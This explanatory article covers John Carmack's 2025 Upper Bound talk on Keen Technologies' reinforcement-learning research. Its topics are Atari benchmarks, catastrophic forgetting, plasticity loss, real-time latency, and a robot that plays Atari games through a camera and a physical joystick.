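# John Carmack's Upper Bound 2025 talk on Keen Technologies' research directions

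## What was the talk, and why does Carmack's company study Atari games?

The American programmer John Carmack gave the talk "Keen Technologies Research Directions" in May 2025 at Upper Bound, the annual conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, Canada. Carmack runs Keen Technologies, a small company that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can learn any intellectual task a human can. By 2025 much of the AI industry was working on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. Their internal settings, or weights, normally stay fixed in use. Carmack's team was instead working on programs that learn to play old Atari video games by trial and error, and had built a robot that plays them with a real joystick.

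### The event and its records

Upper Bound ran at the Edmonton Convention Centre from 20 to 23 May, according to the venue's listing, *Upper Bound 2025* (2025). The organiser, Amii, announced more than 6,000 attendees and billed Carmack as a prominent speaker in its press release *World’s Leading AI Minds Gather in Edmonton for Upper Bound May 20-23* (2025). Carmack posted his slides and notes on X, and the Hacker News user tosh linked to the post in *John Carmack talk at Upper Bound 2025*. The post's ID encodes a time of about 6:30 pm on 22 May in Edmonton, so the talk probably took place on one of the first three days.

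The talk is recorded in a slide deck, a set of notes and a video. The deck, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, has 31 slides of short bullet points, and twelve of the slides are about the robot. Most of the reasoning behind the bullets is in Keen Technologies' longer *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), a working draft in which some sentences break off halfway. Neither the slides nor the notes discuss AI risk. The video followed on 10 July on Amii's page *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), where Amii summarised the argument as a complaint that AI research has grown too comfortable in "turn-based" simulations.

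### Carmack and Keen

Carmack co-founded id Software, where he wrote the games Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake in the 1990s. He then spent about a decade building rockets at Armadillo Aerospace and later led the technical work on virtual reality headsets at Oculus, which Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2014.

Carmack came to AI late, through a job offer he did not take. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, a 2023 interview, he recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI invited him to a conference, where Altman's colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever tried to recruit him. Carmack was flattered because he was not a machine learning expert. He asked Sutskever for a reading list, got about 40 research papers and worked through them.

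Keen dates from 2022 and raised $20 million that August in a round led by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carmack could have paid the money himself but thought that using other people's would make him more disciplined, as he wrote in a tweet quoted in Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*. He left Meta in December to work on Keen full time. The company is named partly after Commander Keen, one of his early games, and its first hires were the engineer Gloria Kennickell and Carmack's brother Peter, as finance chief, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*.

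In September 2023 the company announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-author of its standard textbook, which Carmack says he has read twice. Amii's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), set the goal of a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". Carmack forecast at the time a 60% chance of clear "signs of life" of AGI by 2030. He put his personal chance of getting there at a couple of percent.

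By the time of the talk, Keen had six researchers: Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Carmack, Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. The slide listing them describes the work as "Research, not product". Carmack had been blunter in 2023, when he told Dallas Innovates that he was offering "zero near-term business opportunities". He worried that a company that takes the first profitable exit stops looking further ahead.

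### Learning a game from nothing

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The learning program, called the agent, receives an observation (the pixels on the screen), picks an action (move left, move right, stay put, or press the fire button to serve the ball) and collects a reward (the points for any brick just destroyed). The agent isn't told what a ball is or that losing it is bad.

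The trouble is that rewards come late. The paddle movement that saves the ball earns nothing at that moment, and the points arrive only when the ball gets back up to the wall. Many RL algorithms, including the one Keen runs on its robot, handle this by learning a value estimate, usually written Q(s, a). It is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less:

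Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen next, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the agent makes fifteen decisions a second, a point scored one second from now counts for about 0.86 of a point scored now.

The agent checks each estimate against the next one instead of waiting until the end of the game to find out whether it was right. Suppose it values "left" at 3.0, goes left, breaks a brick worth 1 point and lands in a position whose best action it values at 2.5. The new estimate for "left" is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475, so the agent moves its old estimate a small way toward that figure. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and its theory is among Sutton's best-known contributions. After enough repetitions, the value of the broken brick spreads back to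 the agent's estimate for the paddle movement that made it possible.

The agent also has to try things, so a common rule is to take the action with the highest estimate almost always and a random one now and then. Carmack reports in Keen Technologies' notes that agents that follow their best estimate 90% of the time score much worse than agents that do so 99% of the time. This is plausible because, at fifteen decisions a second, acting randomly 10% of the time means three random moves every two seconds, and in Breakout one wrong move when the ball is moving fast often loses a life.

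No table could hold a separate value for every possible screen, so a neural network computes the estimates from the pixels. The AI company DeepMind showed in 2013 that this works. The Notes by Lex blog post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* describes DeepMind's system as the first deep RL system to reach human level from pixels alone, at least on some games. Carmack combines two papers when he credits that work with "dozens of games". DeepMind tested seven games in 2013 and 49 in its 2015 follow-up in *Nature*. The achievement struck him because he had once argued that cloud streaming would end cheating in multiplayer games because nobody could write a program that played from the picture alone.

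Most such research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an emulator of the Atari 2600 console with an interface for agents. Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta led its development. Amii's *Fireside Chat* (2023), a notice for a public conversation between Bowling and Carmack, calls the ALE instrumental in establishing deep RL as a field. The emulator offers eighteen actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. It draws 60 frames, or screen images, a second. Researchers usually apply a frame skip of 4, which means the agent chooses an action once every four frames and the emulator repeats that action in between.

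In the usual set-up, the emulator also pauses while the agent makes each decision. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), Keen's later paper on the robot, contrasts this with real-time RL, in which the world keeps moving while the agent decides and learns. The agent then has to deal with latency, the delay between an event on screen and the moment the agent's response takes effect.

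### Why not language models?

Carmack wrote in the notes from Keen Technologies that he "consciously chose" not to work on LLMs. He called their achievements awe-inspiring, but thought few people outside the field appreciate how an LLM can "know everything without learning anything".

Carmack's phrase is about when and how learning happens. Taken literally it is wrong, since training an LLM is learning by any technical definition. Developers shuffle an enormous body of text, feed it through the network in large random batches and then normally freeze its weights. Carmack compares this to throwing everything into a blender, which his slide calls an "IID blender" after the statistical term for samples drawn independently from one unchanging source. Humans and animals get a continuous stream of experience and act on it as they go. An agent playing Breakout does too. Each frame looks almost the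 same as the last, and the agent meets new situations only as it gets better.

The notes also give a more specific argument for why the blender works. LLM developers train on batches of millions of samples, and Carmack proposes that these batches are necessary, not just a side effect of using big computing clusters. An LLM that read its training text in order, book by book, would forget each book while reading the next. Even with the text shuffled, a network that learned from one sample at a time might go through a million updates between two mentions of an obscure subject, and each update would disturb what it had stored. Carmack offers no experiment for this, but the underlying weakness is well established. It is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network trains on something new. If he is right, shuffling avoids a problem that an agent learning from its experience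 in order has to solve. Researchers call that problem continual learning, which means learning that goes on through changing tasks, with no separate training phase.

Keen's own practice doesn't follow this contrast strictly. Many RL agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they repeatedly retrain on in random order, much like a small version of the blender. Sutton and Modayil prefer streaming RL, in which the agent learns from each moment once, as it arrives, without storing it. Carmack doubted that such an agent could learn diverse tasks over days of training. The agent that Javed and colleagues later ran on the robot uses a replay buffer, but reserves part of every batch for the newest experience.

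He had a second reason, which would hold even if LLMs had no defects. He told Dallas Innovates that the large laboratories all hire from the same pool of researchers and can copy one another's results within months, which he called "groupthink". He argued that some people should search elsewhere because nobody knows the way to AGI, much as a training run may start from several random points in case one of them leads nowhere, and he described himself as one of those points. In the 2025 notes he made the point more mildly, writing that the blender approach can be "world-changingly valuable" and that plenty of people are already working on it. This second argument is arguably the stronger one, because it would justify a small team's bet on RL even if LLMs were the likelier route, though it would not justify spending a large share of the world's research money that way. Carmack was also "a little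 wary" that LLMs might absorb traditional RL.

### Missteps on the way to Atari

Before turning to Atari, Carmack planned to have a program watch television passively, with a centre of attention that moved around the picture. He reasoned that a system that already understood that objects persist when out of sight should find video games much easier to make sense of. He imagined an endless scrolling wall of videos and playable games that an agent would explore, guided by its curiosity. In the 2023 interview, he still described his daily work as simulations that watched a lot of television and played various games.

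Carmack's "Missteps" slide lists this plan under "Video can wait". Playing several games turned out to pose enough fundamental problems without adding passive video.

Two of the other entries concern working habits. Carmack, who calls himself a "low level guy", began by writing his own code for graphics processors. He then moved up through Nvidia's libraries one at a time before settling on PyTorch, the standard high-level toolkit, which makes it much quicker to try out ideas. He also admits that he stayed too long with small experiments on local machines before renting remote ones. In 2023 he was deliberately putting off scale and wanted to work out "six important things" before spending $100 million on hardware. Renting some machines would have been compatible with that plan, but he evidently came to think he had been too thrifty.

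The last misstep was starting with games for the Sega Master System, a slightly more sophisticated machine than the Atari. Carmack chose it partly "to just be a little contrarian". The Sega emulator also let him switch off the flicker that old hardware produces when it draws too many moving objects. But hardly anyone else used it, so he moved to Atari, where he could compare every experiment with a decade of published results.

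### Why old commercial games?

One reason to use Atari games is that results can be compared with earlier work. Javed and colleagues also give this reason. Researchers understand well how RL algorithms perform on these games in simulation, so they can compare the robot's results with simulated ones. Such comparisons have limits in practice. Carmack found older results mostly replicable, but their assumptions varied, and research software only a few years old could be hard to run.

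He gives equal weight to who made the games. Researchers who build a test environment for their own idea will "inevitably make it easier to look good", he wrote, whereas the designers of commercial games had no theory of learning to promote. The games also differ widely, which raises useful questions, such as why an agent stalls at one point in Qbert or why its scores in Atlantis start to fall after a while. The claim that Atari is unbiased needs some qualification, though, because researchers have been tuning algorithms on the same few dozen games since 2013. A method can come to fit those games even though their designers did not set out to favour it.

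Carmack himself points out another weakness, which is that the emulator is deterministic. The same actions from the same start always produce the same game, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions without looking at the screen. The remedy, called sticky actions, is to make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action, which disrupts any memorised sequence.

Under the heading "Why not Pokemon or Minecraft?", Carmack answered the objection that the field has moved on to richer games by arguing that the simple ones still hold open research questions. He granted that scrolling worlds and 3D graphics would bring new challenges, but said the extra complication would not help answer those questions. Agents that reach good Atari scores typically need far more play than a person does. They also struggle with transfer learning (using what they learned on one game to learn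 another faster) and show loss of plasticity (a declining ability to learn anything new after long training).

Complicated games also make it tempting to give the agent the game's internal data, such as the player's exact position, instead of the screen image. Carmack calls that cheating. PC games had long had bots that played at a superhuman level by reading such data, and he used to say that anyone who could write a bot that played from the pixels deserved to win.

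## Why does Carmack say Atari is not solved, and what would he test instead?

Carmack doesn't think Atari is solved, though he concedes that agents given enough play now match or beat the top reported human scores on most games. The agents need far more experience than a person does, and an agent that has mastered one game usually loses the skill while it learns the next.

### Thirty-nine days or two hours

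Researchers have traditionally allowed an agent 200 million frames per game, or about 38.6 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. On some games, agents needed billions of frames to approach human scores. In Keen Technologies' notes, Carmack says that taking a month to equal "a random grad student" who learned the game in an hour isn't impressive. But he adds that the agent starts out like a baby opening its eyes for the first time, and a baby that could do this in a month would be remarkable.

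The Atari 100k test is much stricter. It allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, which at a frame skip of 4 means 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours. That is also roughly how long the professional tester behind the human scores had to practise, as Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues noted in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). Researchers put all the games on one scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

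A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the tester's level.

EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and uses it to search ahead before each move. Its mean score was 1.904 and its median 1.160, and it beat the human on 14 of the 26 games. Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") two years later. BBF has no such model. It uses a large network and makes eight learning updates per decision, where DeepMind's original agent made one update every four decisions. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, was above 1. A run took ten hours on half of one graphics processor, while EfficientZero used four graphics processors and 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours.

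BBF also depends on partly resetting its network at regular intervals. Every 40,000 updates, it replaces the weights in the last layers with random values and moves the weights in the earlier layers halfway toward random values. At eight updates per decision, this happens about every five and a half minutes of play, and the agent recovers by retraining on its stored experience. Carmack takes the success of these resets as a sign that "something fundamental is not right" with the way the networks learn.

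Progress since then has been modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor, as the leader. Another agent with a learned model, *DyMoDreamer* (2025), had a mean of 1.566 and a median of 0.713. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues reported an interquartile mean of 1.070 against BBF's 1.045 and a median of 1.045 against 0.917, though BBF kept the higher mean. They did not compare their agent with either version of EfficientZero. Their agent passed the human score on 14 games, as many as EfficientZero had five years earlier.

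Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five BBF networks into one agent in November, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). With two updates per decision instead of eight, the interquartile mean rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but this took about eight times the computing. Agents can therefore reach human-level play in two hours on average, but the best of them still lose to the human on nearly half the games.

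### How far to trust the scores

Atari 100k does not use sticky actions, and Carmack objects that an agent could therefore exploit the emulator's predictability. He is right about the test, but that predictability does not explain BBF's results. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF with sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action 25% of the time, and its scores did not fall significantly. They also tried it on 29 Atari games outside the test, which were harder for both BBF and older agents.

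*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) shows the danger more clearly in Sonic the Hedgehog. It describes a script that ignores the screen, tries out simple moves and replays the sequences that have earned the most reward. The script scored 1,904, while PPO, a standard RL algorithm that did see the screen, scored 1,489. The test already included a mild form of sticky actions, so Carmack goes too far when he writes that a memorised history of actions becomes useless with "the slightest amount of noise".

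His complaint about noisy results is better supported. A full game of Pitfall! lasts 20 minutes, so an Atari 100k run fits fewer than six. Researchers now commonly report interquartile means with confidence intervals, which helps, but the number of runs still varies. The BBF scores are averaged over 50 runs per game, while the EfficientZero scores are averaged over only three.

Carmack also points out that a final evaluation and an average taken during training give different numbers. The training average is usually lower because it includes the agent's poor early play. The *DyMoDreamer* scores, for example, come from 100 episodes with the finished network, whereas Javed and colleagues reported the robot's average reward since the start of each run. The training average suits Keen's aims better because an agent that never stops learning has no finished network to evaluate.

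### Going back to an old game

According to Carmack, an agent that masters Breakout and then trains on Ms. Pac-Man for several million updates plays almost randomly when it returns to Breakout. A person would be rusty for a few minutes. The agent relearns Breakout faster than it did the first time, so it has retained something, but Carmack still calls this forgetting "unacceptable".

His explanation is that every weight update changes every value the network computes, for every possible screen. A little calculus shows why. To correct its estimate for action a in situation s, the agent moves its weights along the gradient ∇Q(s, a), the direction that changes this estimate fastest. The estimate for some other situation s′ and action a′ then shifts by approximately

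ΔQ(s′, a′) ≈ α δ ∇Q(s′, a′) · ∇Q(s, a)

where α is the learning rate and δ is the error in the estimate for s. The shift is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and when both games use the same weights they rarely are. While the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man, nothing corrects the damage to its Breakout values. Carmack adds that even purely random disturbances would destroy the old skill eventually. A random walk drifts by about the square root of the number of steps, so a billion updates would move a value some 30,000 times as far as one update does.

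Training on all the games in parallel avoids much of this, because every batch then contains some Breakout. Another solution is to tell the agent which game it is playing, so that it can keep separate weights for each, but Carmack calls that cheating. He sees "no moral difference" between switching games and reaching a new level of the same game, and nobody tells the agent when it reaches a new level. He also rules out indirect hints, such as raising the exploration rate again whenever a new game begins.

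The ban probably makes little difference to an agent in Atari, because it can recognise each game from the screen. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a set of continual learning tests, includes MiniHack tasks that all share the same graphics, so the agent has more trouble noticing that the task has changed.

### Failing at the new game

Besides forgetting the old game, an agent can do badly at the new one, either because nothing it learned earlier helps (a failure of transfer) or because its network can no longer learn much (loss of plasticity).

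In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, including Modayil (then at DeepMind), distinguished plasticity loss from forgetting. They had Rainbow, a strong successor to DeepMind's original agent, cycle through five or ten Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit and no resets. They compared it with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch and so repeats its first-visit performance every time. Forgetting alone could not push Rainbow below that baseline, but in most games it fell below it. Rainbow learned more slowly on each return and sometimes stopped improving. Fewer and fewer units in the network were active, and the weights barely changed even though the errors remained large.

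This is worse than what Carmack describes, since his agents relearned old games faster than before. The long visits may explain the difference. The similarity of the tasks also matters. When Abbas and colleagues cycled Rainbow through variants of a single game, Freeway, it did better each time it returned to a variant.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues made the broader case in *Nature* in 2024 by training standard networks on long sequences of tasks, including image classification, until they learned no better than shallow networks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly gives new random weights to a small share of the least-used units. Chen and colleagues tried a related idea in 2026, resetting a layer only when a few of its weights had grown far larger than the rest. This clearly helped on one of four games, so it is still unclear how best to apply resets.

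Carmack's two examples of failed transfer are weaker evidence. The first is the Sonic challenge that OpenAI built around *Gotta Learn Fast*. An agent could practise on 47 levels and then had a million decisions, or 18.5 hours of play, on each of 11 new ones. Carmack says the winners learned the new levels from scratch. But practice helped in OpenAI's trials. It raised PPO's score from 1,489 to 3,128, while Rainbow's rose only from 2,749 to 2,969, which is within the margin of error. Four human players averaged 7,438 after two hours of practice and one hour on each new level, which still supports his wider point that agents learn new levels poorly compared with people.

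The second example is Gato, a DeepMind network that Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) described in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained it on 604 tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Carmack cites it as proof that learning a new game from scratch beats starting from a network that already knows others. The result comes from a single Atari game, Boxing, one of four tasks that Reed and colleagues held back from training. Gato also learned by imitation, from data that consisted entirely of near-optimal play and other expert behaviour, according to *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022). The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that learn by trial and error.

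*AFEC* (2021) would have been better evidence for Carmack. It describes agents that learned eight randomly chosen Atari games in sequence, with "severely negative" transfer from earlier games to later ones. But Nichol and colleagues list several earlier studies in which practice on some Atari games sped up learning on others, and describe the gains as typically fairly small.

### Store everything or nothing?

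An agent could protect its old skills by rehearsing them, but it would have to store its experience, which the streaming RL that Sutton and Modayil favour rules out. Carmack doubts that streaming can preserve diverse skills and would happily store terabytes of observations. An uncompressed Atari screen of 160 by 210 pixels takes 33,600 bytes at one byte per pixel, so a terabyte holds about 23 days of continuous play if the agent stores one frame per decision.

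Some evidence supports rehearsal. The best method in Powers and colleagues' Atari test was CLEAR, which replays old experience. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting over repeated cycles of tasks by storing old situations with the values the network had given them and penalising the network for drifting from those values. However, they used games simpler than Atari, and their method labels each stored sample with its task, which Carmack's rules forbid.

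Carmack raises a problem with his own proposal. While an agent plays Ms. Pac-Man, it can practise Breakout only from old recordings. Each update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, including actions the agent never tried. If one of those estimates is too high, the error spreads backward to earlier moves. An agent playing Breakout would eventually try the overrated action, score less than expected, and correct the estimate. Recordings can't provide that correction, so the values can drift into what Carmack calls "a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

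Chen and colleagues worked out how large such an error can get in an idealised case. If the agent keeps replaying one rewarded step and always expects to repeat the same action, its estimate rises toward r / (1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent would come to value a single point at 100.

Sutton has since grown more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview about his new company, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". To address forgetting, he would give each weight its own learning rate, which the network also learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network would also keep growing new random units, as in continual backpropagation, mainly to preserve plasticity. This is still a research plan, and Sutton said he hopes to combine the two methods well over the next couple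 of years.

Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood showed in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) that streaming agents can now learn stably on Atari and simulated robots. However, they trained each agent on only one task, and Carmack's doubt is about learning many tasks.

### Exploration

Carmack also thinks that agents explore badly. Even an agent that acts randomly 1% of the time makes a random move about every seven seconds. That move can hurt its play, but it lasts a fifteenth of a second and seldom leads anywhere new.

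One alternative on his slides is options, which are skills lasting many steps that the agent chooses as a single action. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent that creates its own options by learning which parts of a game are hard to reach from one another. On ten especially difficult games, including Montezuma's Revenge, it had the best results of any agent that learns from a single copy of the game instead of many in parallel. It needed 200 million frames per game, which is again 38.6 days of play.

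### The proposed benchmark

Carmack would test for forgetting, transfer and plasticity together. In his proposal an agent plays eight games in turn, 400,000 frames each, and goes through the whole set three times. Only the points from the last cycle count. Sticky actions are on, all eighteen actions are available, and there is no separate evaluation phase. The slide from Keen Technologies reads "400k frames per cycle?", but the figure has to be per game to fit Carmack's remark that the cost is close to that of Atari 100k:

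8 games × 3 cycles × 400,000 = 9.6 million frames

26 games × 400,000 = 10.4 million frames

The score to beat is BBF's when it learns each game from scratch. This is a good choice because it plays the same role as the imaginary forgetful agent of Abbas and colleagues. An agent that learned as well as BBF but forgot everything between visits would only tie. Unless it simply learns faster, an agent has to carry something over from earlier play to win. You couldn't tell from the final total whether it remembered the old games or learned general skills from them, but comparing scores in the first cycle would help.

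Carmack's benchmark would add up scores across games, but games award points on very different scales, and his slide doesn't say how to weight them. The slide also sets no limit on memory. An agent would make 2.4 million decisions over the whole run, so it could store one uncompressed frame for each in about 81 gigabytes. The benchmark would therefore not force anyone to choose between storing experience and streaming it.

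Carmack put question marks after the number of games, the number of cycles and the frame count. He also left open whether to add a control delay or run the games in real time, and whether to switch games only at the end of an episode. If the game is switched mid-episode, the agent may treat the switch as a death and learn to avoid whatever it was doing. It would need a separate signal to distinguish an interruption from a real ending.

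Older continual Atari tests have the same basic shape but much longer visits:

| Test | Games | Frames per visit | Visits per game | Total frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmack's proposal | 8 | 400,000 | 3 | 9.6 million |
| Abbas and colleagues, ten-game version | 10 | 20 million | 5 | 1 billion |
| Powers and colleagues, Atari sequence | 6 | 50 million | 5 | 1.5 billion |

Because the visits are short, Carmack's version needs only about a hundredth as many frames, but it is much harder for agents that learn slowly. The short visits may also hide some loss of plasticity, since the entire run is less than half as long as one visit in the study by Abbas and colleagues. But an agent that updates as often as BBF would still make about 19 million updates, so its network could still lose plasticity.

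Keen has not published results on the benchmark, and no other group appears to have built it. In their 2026 paper, Javed and colleagues tested the robot on six games, but in separate runs, so the agent never had to return to a game after learning another.

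## What did the robot that plays Atari show?

Keen's robot learned six Atari games through a camera and a real joystick, and improved at each within five and a half hours of play. The company hasn't shown that the robot plays as well as a person. Carmack wanted a physical system because he thinks the usual way of running Atari experiments removes a difficulty that every animal and robot faces.

### A game that doesn't wait

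The emulator normally pauses for each decision, so a standard experiment proceeds like a board game. Carmack objects in Keen Technologies' notes that "Reality is not a turn based game", and he planned to show a Go board next to a soccer game. Normally the agent's code calls the emulator when it is ready for another frame. Carmack reverses this, so that the game calls the agent and continues at its own pace whether or not the agent has finished choosing an action. The same agent can then play on an emulator or a physical console.

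An agent playing in real time can act only as often as its network can choose an action. Carmack says that good implementations of classic algorithms manage 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, which is the rate a frame skip of 4 requires. He calls some of the newer, data-efficient agents "orders of magnitude too slow", but that overstates the problem for BBF. On half a graphics processor, BBF takes ten hours to get through 1.9 hours of play, so it is about five times too slow.

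Latency is the other constraint. Keen later measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds on its robot. At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds:

165 / 16.7 ≈ 10 frames

10 / 4 = 2.5 decisions

The ball has moved on by ten frames when the joystick moves, and the agent has already made two more decisions without observing the effect of the first.

Other researchers had studied this problem for years. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, including Sutton, pointed out that a standard agent observes, chooses an action, learns from the previous step and only then acts, so its learning time adds to its reaction time. They moved the action ahead of the learning. In one experiment, a robot arm moved toward an egg, and the agent had to stop the arm when a person pressed a button. The standard agent failed more than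 four times as often as the reordered one, which did about as well as a hard-wired stop.

Ramstedt and Pal then formally defined the problem in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent has exactly one time step to choose an action, and its previous action stays in effect during that step, so the next state depends on the previous action rather than the new one. A standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, did worse under these rules than in turn-based versions of the same simulated tasks. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, an October 2026 paper, cites evidence that language models that read both images and text also score higher when a game pauses for them.

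Carmack also objects to training on many copies of a game at once, described in Keen Technologies' slides as "a crutch". Using many copies makes learning easier because each update draws on more varied experience. He accepts that an algorithm should learn much faster with many copies and that training an AGI will need them. But an animal has only one stream of experience, so he thinks an algorithm that fails with a single copy has a flaw that researchers should find and fix. This is a reasonable way to test algorithms, but it isn't a reason to avoid parallel training in a product, since a fleet of robots could pool its experience.

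### What delay does to different agents

Carmack reports that most classic agents without a model of the game "adapt fine" to added latency, though scores fall quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. He says many of the newer high-performance agents "fall apart". He gives no numbers for either claim.

Suppose an action takes effect d decisions after the agent chooses it. The first d rewards don't depend on that choice, but the later ones still do, so a value estimate remains meaningful and the learning rule needs no change. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and d = 2.5, the delay reduces the value of those later rewards by only about 2.5% (0.99^2.5 ≈ 0.975). The agent mainly loses precision, because it can't be sure where the ball will be when its paddle moves.

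The model in an agent such as EfficientZero predicts the next state from the current state and the current action:

predicted: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

with delay: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t−d))

The agent now plans with a model that links what happens on the screen to the wrong action. BBF has a related weakness because its training includes SPR (self-predictive representations), in which the network learns to predict its own future internal state from the agent's actions. The slides list both SPR and learned world models as doing poorly under latency.

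Published measurements support part of this. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained IMPALA, a model-free agent, on six Atari games with delays from 0 to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays gave significantly lower scores on five of the games and slightly mixed results on Ms. Pac-Man, which Carmack also singles out as tolerant of delay. IMPALA's scores fell on those five games even though it could see its queue of pending actions, so "adapt fine" is generous.

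Scores fell more gently in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021). A Q-learning agent that had no information about the delay scored 2,153 in Name This Game with a delay of 5 steps, 2,013 with 15 and 1,775 with 25. Delay can also slow training far more than it lowers the final score. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, an individual's robotics project, the agent needed about 3 million steps to learn simulated Pong without delay and about 50 million with a constant delay, although its final margin of victory fell only from about 20 points to 18.

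For agents with a model, the closest test is by Valensi, Derman and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay*. They ran EfficientZero on Atari games with delayed actions, then modified it to track the actions it had chosen but not yet carried out. The modified agent applies its model to each pending action in turn, predicts the state in which its new action will take effect, and plans from there. It earned significantly more reward than the original. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) describes a Dreamer agent, which also learns a model, that trained without delay and still did very well on simulated control tasks when delays were short. As delays grew, its performance dropped faster than that of delay-aware versions. Carmack's claim therefore seems right about EfficientZero but too broad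 for world models in general.

Carmack expected that a matching queue of pending actions would recover much of the lost performance, but he dismissed it as "avoiding the problem to be addressed". His objection is reasonable, because someone has to tell the agent how long the delay is. Valensi and colleagues' agent handles random delays, but it receives the current delay as an input, which a joystick doesn't provide.

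A less specific remedy is to include the agent's recent actions in its input. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) explains that with a delay, the same choice on the same screen can lead to different results, depending on which earlier actions have yet to take effect. The agent's habits also change as it learns, which makes the game's rules seem to change. Including recent actions removes that confusion. The paper combined this with shortcuts that carry fresh observations past some of the network's layers. In many simulated tasks, the resulting agents performed almost as well as one that computes instantly, provided each layer was fast enough.

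### The robot in May 2025

The system Carmack presented used an Atari 2600+, a modern console that runs the old games through an emulator. A camera watched the screen, and a gaming laptop with an Nvidia 4090 graphics processor trained the agent as it played, at a frame skip of 4. The team could send actions through a circuit board wired to the joystick port. Khurram Javed also designed the Robotroller, which uses three servo motors to move a real joystick and press its button. On his slide, Carmack called the project "kind of a stunt", but said it was new as far as he knew.

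The eight games were Ms. Pac-Man, Centipede, Qbert, Defender, Krull, Atlantis, Up'n Down and Battle Zone. Many Atari games need someone to pull the console's reset switch after a game ends. All eight restart with the fire button, so Keen did not need another motor to pull the switch.

Seeing the game was relatively easy for the agent. It learned well from a 640 by 480 image, and its network tolerated many kinds of distortion. If the camera stayed still, the agent could even learn from a picture that wasn't cropped to the screen, but what it learned would then be useless from another camera position. Keen solved this with AprilTags, square printed markers similar to QR codes, which let software locate the screen's corners. Poor lighting could interfere with them.

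Carmack was surprised that the hardest part was reading the score, which the agent needs as its reward. Recognising printed digits has been a beginner's exercise in machine learning for decades, but Keen wrote several score readers and still worried that they would fail in front of the audience. The team rejected Yar's Revenge because it hides the score most of the time, and Berzerk because it moves the score around.

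The joystick caused a subtler problem. A simulated agent can switch directly between any two of the eighteen actions, but a real stick has to pass through the positions in between, and the game registers those too. In Atlantis, the player chooses among three guns by holding the stick left, right or centred while pressing fire. If the button goes down before the stick is in position, the wrong gun fires. A plain delay queue wouldn't reproduce this, because it delivers the same actions later without adding the intermediate positions. The *Sim2Real* project independently reached the same conclusion and simulated those positions instead.

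Motors and joysticks also wore out, and Keen responded by limiting the motors' current. In his slides, Carmack nevertheless claims "decent learning in a few hours" and says that human-level performance "looks feasible", especially with a large remote graphics processor. The slides include no scores to support either claim, and a remote processor would add network delay to a system that already has a lot of delay.

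### The rebuilt machine

Javed and colleagues published the finished system in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, for a conference in Montréal in August 2026. Much of the work went into making it last, and several repairs exposed another weak part. The group replaced plastic-geared servos with metal-geared ones, and then a plastic connector broke. Once the robot itself was reliable, its jerky movements began to wear out the joystick, a model that people use for years. Smoother settings solved that, but then a motor that got stuck drew so much current that someone had to restart it by hand.

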